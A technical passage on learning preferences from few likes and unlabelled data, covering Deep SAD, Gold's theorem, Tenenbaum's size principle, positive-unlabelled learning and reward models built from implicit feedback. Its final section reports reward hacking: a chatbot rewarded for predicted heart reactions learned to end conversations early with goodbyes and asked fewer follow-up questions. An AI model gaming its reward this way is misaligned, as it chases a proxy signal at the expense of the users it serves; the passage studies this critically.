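| 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Under both methods, a dislike near the centre matters much more than one far away. Deep SAD penalises the near one more heavily, so a single mislabelled item can have a large effect on training.

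The same paper tested how many negative examples such methods need. Relatively few random images were enough for state-of-the-art detection, even though the images outside a category vary so much. This is encouraging for anyone with only a few rejections, but random images are mostly easy to tell apart from the category, while the employee's rejections are near misses from a program designed to please her.

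Most uses of Deep SAD are in anomaly detection, where normal cases are plentiful and faults are rare. *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021) applies it to radar signals. The derivatives exchange TMX already had a model similar to Deep SVDD, and *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection for Finding Fraud in the Futures Market* (2023) explores Deep SAD as a way to use the exchange's small set of known frauds. *Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026) describes using it to detect electrical arcs between trains and overhead lines. In that paper, the threshold may be the 95th percentile of the training scores, which rejects about 5 per cent of the training items. This rule is sensible with thousands of normal readings, but with three likes it amounts to accepting anything no further from the centre than the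 furthest like.

These applications are weak evidence about personal preferences. Deep SAD assumes that most unlabelled items are normal, so its first sum pulls all of them towards c. In the earlier example, the employee would have approved only 17 of the 95 drafts she ignored, so training would pull 78 unacceptable drafts towards the centre of her likes.

### Why likes can't correct a guess that is too large

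A network trained only on likes can reduce their distance from c to zero by mapping every possible input to c, but then it accepts everything. Deep SVDD prevents this by restricting the network, for example by leaving out the constant terms that would let it produce the same output for every input. A labelled dislike also prevents it, because the penalty 1/d² grows without limit as the disliked item approaches c.

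The cheating network is an extreme case of a general problem. A like that falls outside a guess shows that the guess is too small. But if the guess contains the true category and other things too, every like will fit it, however many the person provides.

E. Mark Gold proved a stronger result in a 1967 paper on identifying a language from its sentences. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the proof in simple terms. A language is a set of sentences, and the learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from it, in which each one appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. A family of languages is learnable if one learner succeeds with every language in the family, whatever the order of the sentences.

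The proof also applies to email lengths. Suppose the employee either has a maximum length for replies, measured in whole paragraphs, or accepts any length. The learner sees only lengths she accepts. One cautious strategy is to guess the smallest maximum that fits the examples, so if the longest reply so far has four paragraphs, the learner guesses "up to four". If she has a maximum, this guess eventually becomes correct, because a reply of that length eventually turns up. If she accepts any length, longer replies keep turning up and the guess never stops changing.

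No other strategy does better, because an opponent who chooses the order of the examples can make any learner fail on some rule. The opponent shows only one-paragraph replies until the learner settles on "up to one", then adds two-paragraph replies until it settles on "up to two", and so on. If the learner never settles on the current rule, the opponent never adds longer replies, and the learner fails on that rule. If the learner settles on each rule in turn, the sequence includes every length, so the correct answer is "any length", but the learner has changed its guess infinitely often.

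The problem becomes easy if the sequence also includes rejections. The learner guesses "any length" until the first rejection, which permanently rules out that guess. From then on, it guesses that the limit is the longest length approved so far.

Johnson stresses that the difficulty comes from how the languages in a family relate to each other, regardless of how complex each one is. A family with one language is trivially learnable, and so is an infinite family in which no two languages share a sentence. The theorem also covers every learner, including one that prefers simple rules or treats the absence of an expected sentence as evidence against a guess.

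Johnson nevertheless thinks that psychologists can conclude little from Gold's theorem. Gold requires a learner to identify the language exactly from every possible sequence of sentences, however strange, but allows unlimited time. A child has to cope only with normal sequences and may end up with a slightly different language, but has only a few years to learn it. Johnson suggests that the theorem is about as relevant to psychology as Gödel's incompleteness theorem is to calculators. No calculator can compute every arithmetical truth, but the ones it can't compute don't arise in normal use.

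The same caution applies to learning preferences. A system doesn't need to identify an employee's taste exactly, and she isn't choosing examples to defeat it. But it has very few examples to learn from. Johnson cites an estimate that a child acquires a language after about 4,280,000 sentences, while a new user may provide three marks. He also shows that any learner with a fixed deadline can fail in the worst case, even with only two overlapping languages. Similarly, the employee's first three approvals might fit both "up to five paragraphs" and "up to ten".

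### What makes the problem solvable

One remedy is to consider fewer hypotheses. If the rule "any length" is excluded, guessing the longest approved length succeeds on every remaining rule. SVDD restricts its hypotheses to spheres in the chosen feature space. Such restrictions help only if the true category is among the remaining hypotheses. For example, the preferences of an employee who likes short and long replies but not medium ones don't fit any rule of the form "up to k paragraphs".

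A prior is a softer restriction. It gives each hypothesis a probability before any examples arrive, perhaps based on what other people have liked. Gold's theorem still applies to learners with priors, so a prior doesn't guarantee success on every sequence. But a prior that gives common tastes a high probability can greatly improve predictions for most users.

The remaining option is to assume something about how the examples are chosen. Gold's opponent can hold back long replies for as long as necessary, so their absence isn't evidence that the employee doesn't want them. Suppose instead that each approved reply's length is drawn at random from all the lengths she accepts, with every length equally likely. If she accepted up to ten paragraphs, the chance that 20 approved replies in a row would all have five or fewer is (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million, so the absence of longer replies is now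 strong evidence that she doesn't want them.

### The size principle

At the end of the 1990s, Tenenbaum turned this reasoning into a theory of how people learn concepts from a few positive examples. Let h be a hypothesis about which items belong to the category, and |h| the number of items it contains. If the examples are independent random draws from the category, the probability of n particular examples is

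(1/|h|)ⁿ

if they all belong to h, and 0 if any of them doesn't. Among the hypotheses that fit, the smaller ones make the examples more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with n. This is the size principle.

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* illustrates this with a number game. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule. The player sees a few numbers chosen at random from those the program accepts and has to work out which others it accepts. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. The table shows how many times more probable the examples are under "powers of two from 2 to 64" than under each alternative.

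| Alternative hypothesis | Numbers in it | Lead of powers of two after 16 | Lead after all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even numbers up to 100 | 50 | 8.3 | 4,823 |
| All numbers from 2 to 64 | 63 | 10.5 | 12,155 |
| All numbers from 1 to 100 | 100 | 16.7 | 77,160 |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

In the first row, one set has six numbers and the other has 50, so after four examples the smaller set leads by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Four even numbers picked at random would very rarely all be powers of two.

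The last row shows why the size principle needs a prior. The four examples are about five times as probable under the set that contains only them as under the set of the six powers of two. Tenenbaum considers a rule like this logically possible but psychologically implausible, and leaves it out of his hypotheses. Prior odds of 100 to 1 against the rule would also be enough to reject it after four examples. But if 20 draws, with repeats allowed, had never included 4 or 32, they would favor the rule by about 3,300 to 1, which would outweigh those prior odds.

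The probability that the program accepts a new number is the sum of the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. Suppose the only hypotheses are the powers of two, the even numbers and all numbers up to 100, with equal priors. After the example 16, the probability that the program accepts 10 is about 15 per cent. After all four examples, it is about 0.02 per cent. The same method can therefore leave the player unsure at first and nearly certain three examples later.

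The same approach works for continuous features. If the acceptable lengths form an unknown interval, the examples cover a range r, and a particular prior treats all scales alike, the probability that a length beyond the range by a distance d is acceptable is

(1 + d/r)^(−(n−1)).

The employee's three approved drafts have lengths from 3 to 5, so r = 2 and n = 3. The probability falls to one half at 0.83 beyond either end, which gives a range of about 2.2 to 5.8. SVDD accepts only lengths from 3 to 5, if the warmth is the same. The developer can raise the threshold when a bad reply would do more harm, and at 0.9 the range shrinks to about 2.9 to 5.1. Conservative concepts and the researcher Jessica Taylor's proposal for learning them start from a similar preference for small categories.

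The formula fails for warmth because all three approved drafts are rated 6. This makes r zero, so the formula gives every other warmth rating a probability of zero. A developer could avoid this by treating a rating of 6 as anything from 5.5 to 6.5, or by setting a minimum width for the interval. Biased discriminant analysis has a similar problem when a few liked examples agree perfectly.

### How people generalise from a few examples

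In Tenenbaum's number game experiment, eight people rated the probability that each of 30 test numbers fit a hidden rule. After seeing only 16 as an example, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 somewhat higher than 9 or 6, and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and all other numbers near 0. They did the same for multiples of ten after seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, even though those examples are also multiples of five.

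When the four examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple arithmetical rule, people judged other numbers by how close they were to the examples. Their ratings fell below one half about two or three numbers beyond the largest or smallest example.

Tenenbaum's model reproduces these patterns with 5,083 hypotheses, of which 33 are arithmetical rules and the rest are intervals. Its predictions have an R² of 0.91 with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect fit. He removed parts of the model one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the size principle, R² fell to 0.74, because the predictions no longer became more certain as examples accumulated. A version that kept only the smallest hypothesis had an R² of 0.47. It did well on powers of two but was far too strict after one example.

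In a second experiment, people learned an invented word from photographs of objects. They saw one example or three (such as three dalmatians, three dogs of different kinds or three assorted animals), then chose other members of the category from 24 objects. After three examples, they usually settled on the most specific category that fitted. The full model had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.83 without the size principle and 0.76 with only the smallest hypothesis.

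The experiment closest to the email problem used dots on a screen, which represented healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol. In each of 216 trials, six people saw between 2 and 50 dots and had to draw the rectangle they thought the dots came from. They left a larger margin around the dots when the dots were widely spread, and a smaller one when there were more dots. Only the full model predicted both effects. The smallest enclosing rectangle has no margin, and a model without the size principle leaves the same margin every time.

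Learning was much slower with rectangles than with arithmetical rules. Tenenbaum estimates that it takes around 50 examples to settle on the smallest rectangle. Rectangles overlap heavily, and one slightly larger than the best fit is only slightly less probable. A program should therefore need far fewer approvals to learn a clear-cut preference, such as "no exclamation marks", than to find the limits of acceptable length.

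These experiments were small, and Tenenbaum adjusted one or two parameters of the models to fit the data. He also chose the hypotheses to match how people think about numbers, and nobody has a comparable list of what an employee might like in an email. The strongest support for the size principle is that the models fit worse without it in three quite different tasks. In the number and rectangle tasks, though, participants were told that the examples were random members of the category, and we rarely know that the things a person approves are a random sample of what they like.

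### Who chose the examples

Psychologists call random draws from the category itself strong sampling. Under weak sampling, items are chosen independently of the category, and the person then judges whether they belong. In Tenenbaum's example, a learner picks objects and asks a teacher to label them. The likelihood is then 1 for every hypothesis that fits the labels, however many items it covers. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, any advantage the powers of two have over the even numbers comes from the prior, and seeing more powers of two wouldn't change that.

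The employee's verdicts on the 100 drafts are closer to weak sampling, because the program chose what to write. If it happened to write only drafts of three to five paragraphs, her approvals would all fall in that range whatever her taste. A program that applied the size principle would still treat the pattern as evidence that she dislikes longer replies, and would then be even less likely to write them. If she had picked three replies from years of sent mail, strong sampling would be a better description, though people often choose the most recent or memorable items instead of random ones.

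A learner can draw still stronger conclusions from examples chosen to teach. A teacher who wants to convey "even numbers" would avoid showing four powers of two, because they suggest the wrong rule. Someone who accepts emails of 10 to 20 lines could show one of 10 lines and one of 20. Under strong sampling, the interval formula puts the halfway points for these two examples at 0 and 30 lines. A learner who knows that the examples mark the limits can infer that the range is 10 to 20 lines.

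The system may wrongly assume that the user chose the liked examples to teach it. Someone who clicks "like" on two emails while clearing an inbox isn't trying to show the limits of what they like. Interfaces could reduce the ambiguity by asking for a particular kind of example, such as "the longest reply you would send".

### The effect of one rejection

In Tenenbaum's scheme, every hypothesis that contains a negative example has a likelihood of zero. A like from the category can only change the odds between the hypotheses that fit it, while a rejection eliminates some of those hypotheses.

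A rejection is more useful when it eliminates a hypothesis that is still plausible. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, a rejection of 10 eliminates the even numbers, but these were already 4,800 times less likely than the powers of two, assuming equal priors. The same rejection would have been much more useful after 16 alone. A rejection of 87 would eliminate neither hypothesis. If the program rejected 32, every hypothesis in the table would fail except the one that leaves out 4 and 32, and the player would have to reconsider rules that had seemed too contrived.

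With continuous features, rejecting an example on one side of the approved range can also change predictions on the other side. If the employee has approved three drafts with lengths from 3 to 5, the interval formula gives a probability of 0.44 that length 2 is acceptable. If the employee then rejects a draft of length 6, that probability falls to 0.35. The rejection rules out intervals that include 6, and the shorter ones that remain are less likely to extend far downwards. SVDD did the opposite in the earlier example, where rejecting a warm draft made it accept colder ones. Both methods favour small regions, but a rejection has opposite effects on the far side because SVDD must fit a single circle, while Tenenbaum's method averages over many possible intervals.

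If a system eliminates hypotheses outright, one careless click can permanently rule out the correct category. A developer can allow for mistakes by assuming, say, that 5 per cent of verdicts on single items are wrong. A rejection of 10 then favours the powers of two over the even numbers by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. Under strong sampling, each additional liked power of two favours the powers-of-two hypothesis by 8.3 to 1, so one rejection is stronger evidence than one additional like but weaker than two. Under weak sampling, additional liked powers of two provide no evidence either way, and only a verdict on a number that belongs to just one of the sets, such as 10, can separate the two hypotheses.

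## Treating unmarked items as unlabelled, not as disliked

One-class methods don't use the drafts that the employee ignored. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, object that this discards useful information. The ignored drafts show what the program usually writes, and therefore how much her approvals reveal about her taste. But she would have approved some of them (17 in this case), so positive-unlabelled (PU) learning treats them as a mixture of good and bad drafts in unknown proportions.

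Two quantities describe the mixture. The class prior, π, is the share of all items that the person likes, whether or not they marked them. The employee likes 20 of the 100 drafts, so π = 0.2. The labelling propensity, c, is the probability that she marks a draft she likes. She marked three of the 20, so c = 0.15. The program's data contain only the product of the two, 0.2 × 0.15, which is the 3 per cent of drafts she marked. An employee who liked six drafts and marked half of them would also have marked 3 per cent.

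Most PU methods assume that the items a person marks are a random sample of all the items they like, so c is the same for every liked item. Elkan and Noto call such items "selected completely at random" (SCAR). If an employee reads only the first ten drafts, the ones they mark satisfy SCAR if the program shows the drafts in random order, but not if it shows the shortest ones first.

### Dividing by the propensity

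Suppose the program trains an ordinary classifier to tell the approved drafts from all the others. For a draft x, the classifier learns g(x), the probability that she marks the draft as approved. The developer wants f(x), the probability that she likes it. She approves only drafts she likes, so

g(x) = f(x) × (probability that she marks x, given that she likes it).

Under SCAR the second factor is always c, which gives Elkan and Noto's correction:

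f(x) = g(x) / c.

The correction raises probabilities that are too low. If she has a 0.9 chance of liking a draft, the chance that she approves it is only 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. Without the correction, a program that sends only drafts scoring above 0.5 would send nothing. Dividing by 0.15 restores the 0.9. This doesn't change the order of the drafts, so a program that only ranks them can leave it out.

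To estimate c, Elkan and Noto hold back some of the marked items and average g(x) over them. This average equals c if the person was certain to like each of those items, because then f(x) = 1 and g(x) = c. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, where a fifth of the positives had labels, the estimate was 0.193. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) call this assumption unrealistic, because it requires the features to show with certainty that each positive item is positive. Suppose she likes the most promising kind of draft only half the time, for reasons the features don't capture, and all her approvals are of that kind. Then g(x) is 0.075 for those drafts, so the program estimates c at 0.075 instead of 0.15 and puts her chance of liking them at 1 instead of 0.5.

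Elkan and Noto also use the result to split each unlabelled item in two. One copy counts as a like with weight

w(x) = ((1 − c) / c) × g(x) / (1 − g(x)),

and the other counts as a dislike with weight 1 − w(x). If the employee ignores the draft that she had a 0.9 chance of liking, its weight as a like is 0.88. Her silence is hardly evidence against it, because she ignores 85 per cent of what she likes.

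They tested both methods on finding proteins that belonged in a specialised database. The training data contained 2,453 known members and 4,906 unlabelled records, of which 348 were also members. Splitting the unlabelled records gave an F1 score (a combination of precision and the share of members found) of 0.942, and dividing by c gave 0.931. Both scores were above the 0.928 of the best earlier method and close to the 0.947 of a classifier with all the true labels. However, the known members were 88 per cent of all the positives in the data, while the employee marked only 15 per cent of hers.

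### Estimating errors without confirmed dislikes

du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, took a different route, which doesn't require any item to be certainly positive. It uses the class prior to estimate how often a classifier is wrong. A classifier's risk is its average loss over all items:

risk = πA + (1 − π)D.

Here A is the average loss on liked items, and D is the average loss on disliked items. Without confirmed dislikes, the developer can't measure D. But the unlabelled items are a mixture of likes and dislikes, so if the developer scores them all as though they were dislikes, their average loss is

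U = πB + (1 − π)D,

where B is the average loss on liked items when scored as dislikes. Rearranging gives (1 − π)D = U − πB, and therefore

risk = πA + U − πB.

The developer can estimate all three terms from liked and unlabelled items. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples. The formula requires the unlabelled items to be a random sample of all items, including those the person marked, so the program would use all 100 drafts.

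Suppose the employee likes 20 per cent of drafts, and a classifier rejects 10 per cent of the drafts she likes and accepts 5 per cent of those she dislikes. Its true error rate is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06. It accepts 22 per cent of all drafts, and a developer who treated every unlabelled draft as a dislike would count all of these as mistakes. The formula corrects this by subtracting the accepted drafts that she likes, which are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the total. Adding the 0.02 that she likes but the classifier rejects gives 0.02 + 0.22 − 0.18 = 0.06.

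Training requires a smoother loss than a count of mistakes. If an item's loss as a like and its loss as a dislike always add up to 1, the formula simplifies to 2πA + U − π. The developer can then train an ordinary classifier to separate likes from unlabelled items, with a weight of 2π on the likes. du Plessis and colleagues showed that common convex losses, such as the one in the support vector machine, can put the boundary in the wrong place under this scheme. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, which makes its minimum easy to find. Losses that add up to 1 can't be convex, so the unbiased version was harder to train. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) introduced a formulation that is convex and still cancels the bias.

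### Keeping the estimate above zero

The unbiased estimate also fails when the classifier is flexible enough to memorise its examples. Suppose a neural network accepts the employee's three approved drafts and rejects the other 97. It makes no mistakes on the known likes, so A = 0 and B = 1. It accepts 3 per cent of all drafts, so U = 0.03. The estimated error rate is 0 + 0.03 − 0.2 = −0.17, which is impossible. The true rate is 17 per cent, because the network rejects 17 drafts that she likes. With some losses, the estimate has no lower limit, and training can keep reducing it by making the network more confident about the items it has memorised.

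Kiryo and colleagues observed that the part of the formula that stands in for errors on disliked items, U − πB, can't be negative in reality. They therefore replaced the estimate with

πA + max(0, U − πB).

In the example, this gives an estimate of 0 instead of −0.17. That is still too low, but the network no longer benefits from memorising more. When U − πB falls too far below zero on a small batch of examples, the training procedure also adjusts the network to raise it again.

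They trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. With the unbiased estimate, the error on new digits started low but ended higher than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. The non-negative version ended with the lowest error of the three. In larger tests with 1,000 positives, this version beat ordinary training with a few hundred confirmed negatives on three of four datasets and matched it on the other. The non-negative correction therefore makes PU learning work with neural networks, but these tests used far more positives than one employee provides. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still starts from both estimators.

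The estimators need a value for π, and Elkan and Noto point out that how to find it depends on how the developer collected the data. If every item comes from one pool, π is the share of marked items divided by c. But if the likes come from a folder of saved replies and the unlabelled items from somewhere else, π can't be recovered without a further assumption, because the ratio of likes to unlabelled items doesn't show how much the person likes. Kiryo and colleagues treat π as known, and tested errors of up to 20 per cent in its value. Setting it too low did more damage than setting it too high, and on one dataset a value 20 per cent too high gave the best result. A developer who doesn't know whether the employee would approve 6 or 20 drafts could be wrong by much more than 20 per cent.

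Theory gives some reason to use the ignored drafts even so. For classifiers that aren't too flexible, PU learning has a better guarantee than training on confirmed likes and dislikes when

π/√(likes) + 1/√(unlabelled items) < (1 − π)/√(dislikes).

For the employee's three approvals, two rejections and 100 drafts without verdicts, the left side is about 0.22 and the right side about 0.57, so by this measure the drafts are more useful than the rejections. However, the comparison assumes that all the examples are random samples, and with only three approvals, both guarantees are too loose to be very informative.

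### Unlabelled attempts in robot learning

Xu and Denil brought the non-negative estimator into reward learning in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019). In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from a robot's own attempts, and the robot earns reward for attempts that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. This works while the robot performs poorly. Once the robot starts to succeed, the classifier has to label successful attempts as negative, and may do so by using irrelevant details such as the lighting. Xu and Denil instead treated the attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

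They also used the estimator to correct an ordinary reward model, which may give very high scores to situations unlike its training data. They treated the annotated situations as positives and the robot's own experience as unlabelled, then set the reward to zero wherever the resulting classifier flagged the score as unreliable. They report large improvements from both uses. The class prior was still hard to set, because the share of successful attempts rises as the robot learns. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which used a similar loss on a fixed set of recordings, set the prior to 0.5 throughout.

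### When people mark some kinds of item more than others

Developers of language models have many unlabelled replies and few marks, such as copying, sharing or a heart. People copy a satisfying recipe more often than a satisfying joke, so the marked replies are a skewed sample of the replies people like. Because of this selection bias, the "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption is unlikely to hold.

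Suppose a chatbot gives 500 factual answers and 500 chat replies. The factual answers satisfy 200 people, of whom 80 copy the answer. The chat replies satisfy 300 people, of whom 15 copy the reply. Across both kinds, 95 of the 500 satisfied people copy the response, so the pooled propensity is 0.19. Suppose the developer knows this number.

| | Factual answers | Chat replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
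| True satisfaction | 40% | 60% |
| Propensity to copy when satisfied | 40% | 5% |
| Share copied | 16% | 3% |
| Share copied ÷ 0.19 | 84% | 16% |

The corrected estimates average 50 per cent, which is the true overall figure, but they put the two kinds of reply in the wrong order. The raw copy rates were already in the wrong order, and dividing both by the same number can't change that. Elkan and Noto's method of estimating c makes the estimates worse here. If the classifier's only input is the kind of reply, the average of g(x) over the 95 copied replies is 0.14, and the corrected satisfaction for factual answers is 115 per cent. Because satisfaction can't exceed 100 per cent, the developer can at least tell that an assumption has failed.

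Dividing by the right propensity for each kind gives the correct values, 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.4 and 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6, but the developer would need to know those propensities. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods for biased positives either have to estimate a propensity for every item or make overly restrictive assumptions about how people assign labels.

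The damage depends on what the developer uses the scores for. Some training methods compare only answers to the same prompt. If propensity depended only on the prompt, it would be the same for all of those answers, and their copy rates would rank them correctly. These methods go wrong when propensity differs between answers to the same prompt. For example, someone who asks why their bread didn't rise might get a list of causes or a conversation about their kitchen. If people copy lists more often than conversation, a chatbot that learns from copying will tend to write lists, even for people who would have preferred to talk.

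### Modelling the preference and the action separately

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for this situation. They treat a copy as the product of two hidden yes-or-no variables:

copy = preference × action.

Preference is 1 if the reply satisfies the user. Action is 1 if the user is in a position to give feedback, in the sense that they would copy the reply if it satisfied them. The two variables divide the replies into four groups. In the example, if the propensity to act is the same for satisfied and dissatisfied users, the groups have these sizes:

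| Group | Copied? | Factual answers | Chat replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfied and active | Yes | 80 | 15 |
| Satisfied but passive | No | 120 | 285 |
| Dissatisfied but active | No | 120 | 10 |
| Dissatisfied and passive | No | 180 | 190 |

An uncopied chat reply has a 59 per cent chance (285/485) of having satisfied the user, compared with 29 per cent for an uncopied factual answer. Counting both as dislikes would therefore mislabel the chat replies about twice as often.

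ImplicitRM learns two estimators, one for preference and one for action. Each is a small neural network that takes its input from a frozen language model. If they give a reply a probability a of satisfying the user and b of finding the user active, the predicted probability of a copy is ab. For an uncopied reply, Bayes' rule gives a probability of

a(1 − b) / (1 − ab)

that the user was satisfied but passive, with similar formulas for the other two groups. Training alternates between two operations:

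1. With both estimators held fixed, calculate each reply's probability of belonging to each group. A copied reply certainly belongs to the satisfied and active group.
2. With those probabilities held fixed, train the preference estimator to predict the two satisfied groups and the action estimator to predict the two active groups.

A theorem justifies the word "unbiased". If the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones, the preference estimator's training loss equals, on average, the loss it would have if the developer knew everyone's true preferences. In the short proof, a copied reply counts as a like, an uncopied reply counts as a like in proportion to the true probability that the person liked it, and together they average to the true rate of likes.

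This condition is very hard to meet. To know the true probability that an uncopied reply satisfied the user, the developer must already know how preference varies from reply to reply, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn. So the theorem shows that training wouldn't move a correct model away from the truth, but not that training will find the correct model.

### Whether the two can be told apart

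The copies alone can't separate how often people like an answer from how often they copy one they like. We can estimate only the product ab of the satisfaction rate and the propensity to copy, which is 0.16 for factual answers and 0.03 for chat. Satisfaction rates of 40 per cent for factual answers and 60 per cent for chat fit these products if the propensities are 40 and 5 per cent. Satisfaction rates of 80 and 15 per cent fit equally well if the propensity is 20 per cent for both. More data would make the two products more precise but wouldn't help us choose between these explanations.

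Alternating between the two operations doesn't help. Suppose the current estimates for chat are 15 per cent satisfaction and 20 per cent action, when the true rates are 60 and 5. ImplicitRM counts the 15 copied replies as satisfying and estimates that 500 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 60 more of the 500 replies satisfied a passive user. The total is 75 satisfying replies, or 15 per cent, so the next round of training leaves the wrong estimates unchanged. The same happens with any pair of rates whose product is the observed copy rate.

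The two training losses are also symmetric. Swapping the networks' roles would fit the copies equally well, so the data can't show which network models preference. If both start at 0.5 for every reply and can fit the two kinds of reply freely, they receive identical updates and end up at the square root of the copy rate. This is 40 per cent for factual answers, which happens to be right, and 17 per cent for chat, so factual answers would still wrongly rank above chat. Real networks start from different random weights, so they could reach other estimates, but the differences would have nothing to do with what users prefer. Wang and colleagues give no argument that their method finds the true pair of probabilities.

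Outside information can settle the question. A developer might know that whether users act on a preference depends only on the type of request, while the preference itself also depends on the quality of the reply. Copy rates would then rank replies correctly within one type of request, but comparing types would still require some knowledge of the propensities to act. Ratings give more direct information about preferences. If the developer asked a random 100 recipients of each kind of reply whether it satisfied them, and they all answered, the two satisfaction rates would each have a standard error of about five percentage points, which is small enough to reject 84 and 16 per cent. The developer could then use the millions of unrated replies to learn finer distinctions.

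### What the ImplicitRM tests measured

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. HelpSteer contains ratings of helpfulness, UltraFeedback contains overall scores assigned by the language model GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF contains ratings of how harmful an answer is. They converted each rating to a like or a dislike at the median, then hid most of these labels to simulate implicit feedback. The test answers kept their true labels. The table gives R², where 1 means a perfect prediction of those labels.

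| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmarked answers counted as dislikes | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Unbiased PU estimator | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Non-negative PU estimator | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback comes from no longer counting unmarked answers as dislikes, a change the older positive-unlabelled (PU) estimators already make. ImplicitRM adds a smaller gain, but a competing method has a lower average absolute error on both datasets.

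More importantly, the simulated users don't seem to have the selection bias that ImplicitRM is designed to handle. According to the appendix, the chance that a simulated user acts depends only on whether the answer is a like or a dislike, and a random adjustment then sets the share of likes that are marked. Liked answers of every kind are therefore equally likely to be marked, which is the SCAR assumption. The tests don't include anything like the difference between factual answers and chat.

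Under SCAR, a method can score well without separating preference from action. If half the likes are marked, a model that counts unmarked answers as dislikes will give an obvious like a score of about 0.5. The square-root solution gives it 0.71, which is closer to the true value of 1, so R² improves without any change in the order of the answers. Wang and colleagues also found that freezing the action estimator lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.79 to 0.65. They read this as evidence that propensities differ between answers, but the frozen estimator may have been stuck at the wrong overall rate, which would lower R² even if every like had the same propensity.

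They then used the reward models to train two language models and measured the share of safe responses to harmful requests, with a third language model as the judge. On one benchmark, HarmBench, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 when trained with ImplicitRM, 0.91 with the best competing reward model and 0.84 with a reward model that counted unmarked answers as dislikes. So training with the better reward models did lead to safer responses. However, all the reward models learned from the same simulated marks. A test with real users would need both a record of which replies they copied and an independent measure of whether the replies satisfied them.

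### Predicting the reaction itself

Meta has run a live experiment with users of its chatbot, Meta AI, but without PU correction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, which they call a Love Reaction. Users give one by pressing and holding a message, and only about 0.1 per cent of messages receive one. The researchers oversampled replies with hearts to make up 10 per cent of the million training examples, and labelled every reply without a heart as zero.

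In Elkan and Noto's terms, this model estimates only g(x), the probability of a mark. Han and colleagues describe hearts as a practical proxy and don't claim to optimise satisfaction itself. Under SCAR, the proxy would rank replies correctly, and oversampling wouldn't change the order because it multiplies the odds of a heart by the same factor for every reply.

Another advantage of predicting hearts is that the developer can check the predictions. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. Some evidence also suggests that hearts reflect something people value. New users' odds of being active in the second week were 8 per cent higher for each additional ten percentage points in the share of replies they gave hearts to on their first day. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy chatting may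 both give more hearts and come back more often.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
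| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1 to 19 per cent for the smaller gain and 19 to 37 per cent for the larger. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

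The rise in goodbyes is an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the highest weight on hearts learned to end conversations before the user had finished. In one example, it repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes from the model with the lower weight, but its replies contained "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline's.

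Selection bias may explain the 28 per cent gain in hearts. The rate of hearts is the share of replies that satisfy users multiplied by the propensity, which is the chance that a satisfied user leaves a heart. A model can therefore raise the rate by satisfying more users or by writing replies that satisfied users are more likely to heart. If half of all replies satisfied users both before and after training, a rise in propensity from 0.2 to 0.256 per cent would produce the whole gain. The live test also counts hearts, so it can't distinguish a rise in propensity from a rise in satisfaction.

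Other results suggest that propensity played some part. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts were already most common. The reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual replies, although people do give hearts to answers they believe are correct. The researchers concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style. People may well have enjoyed the warmer tone, but the gain in hearts came with a lower helpfulness score from a model trained on annotators' comparisons.

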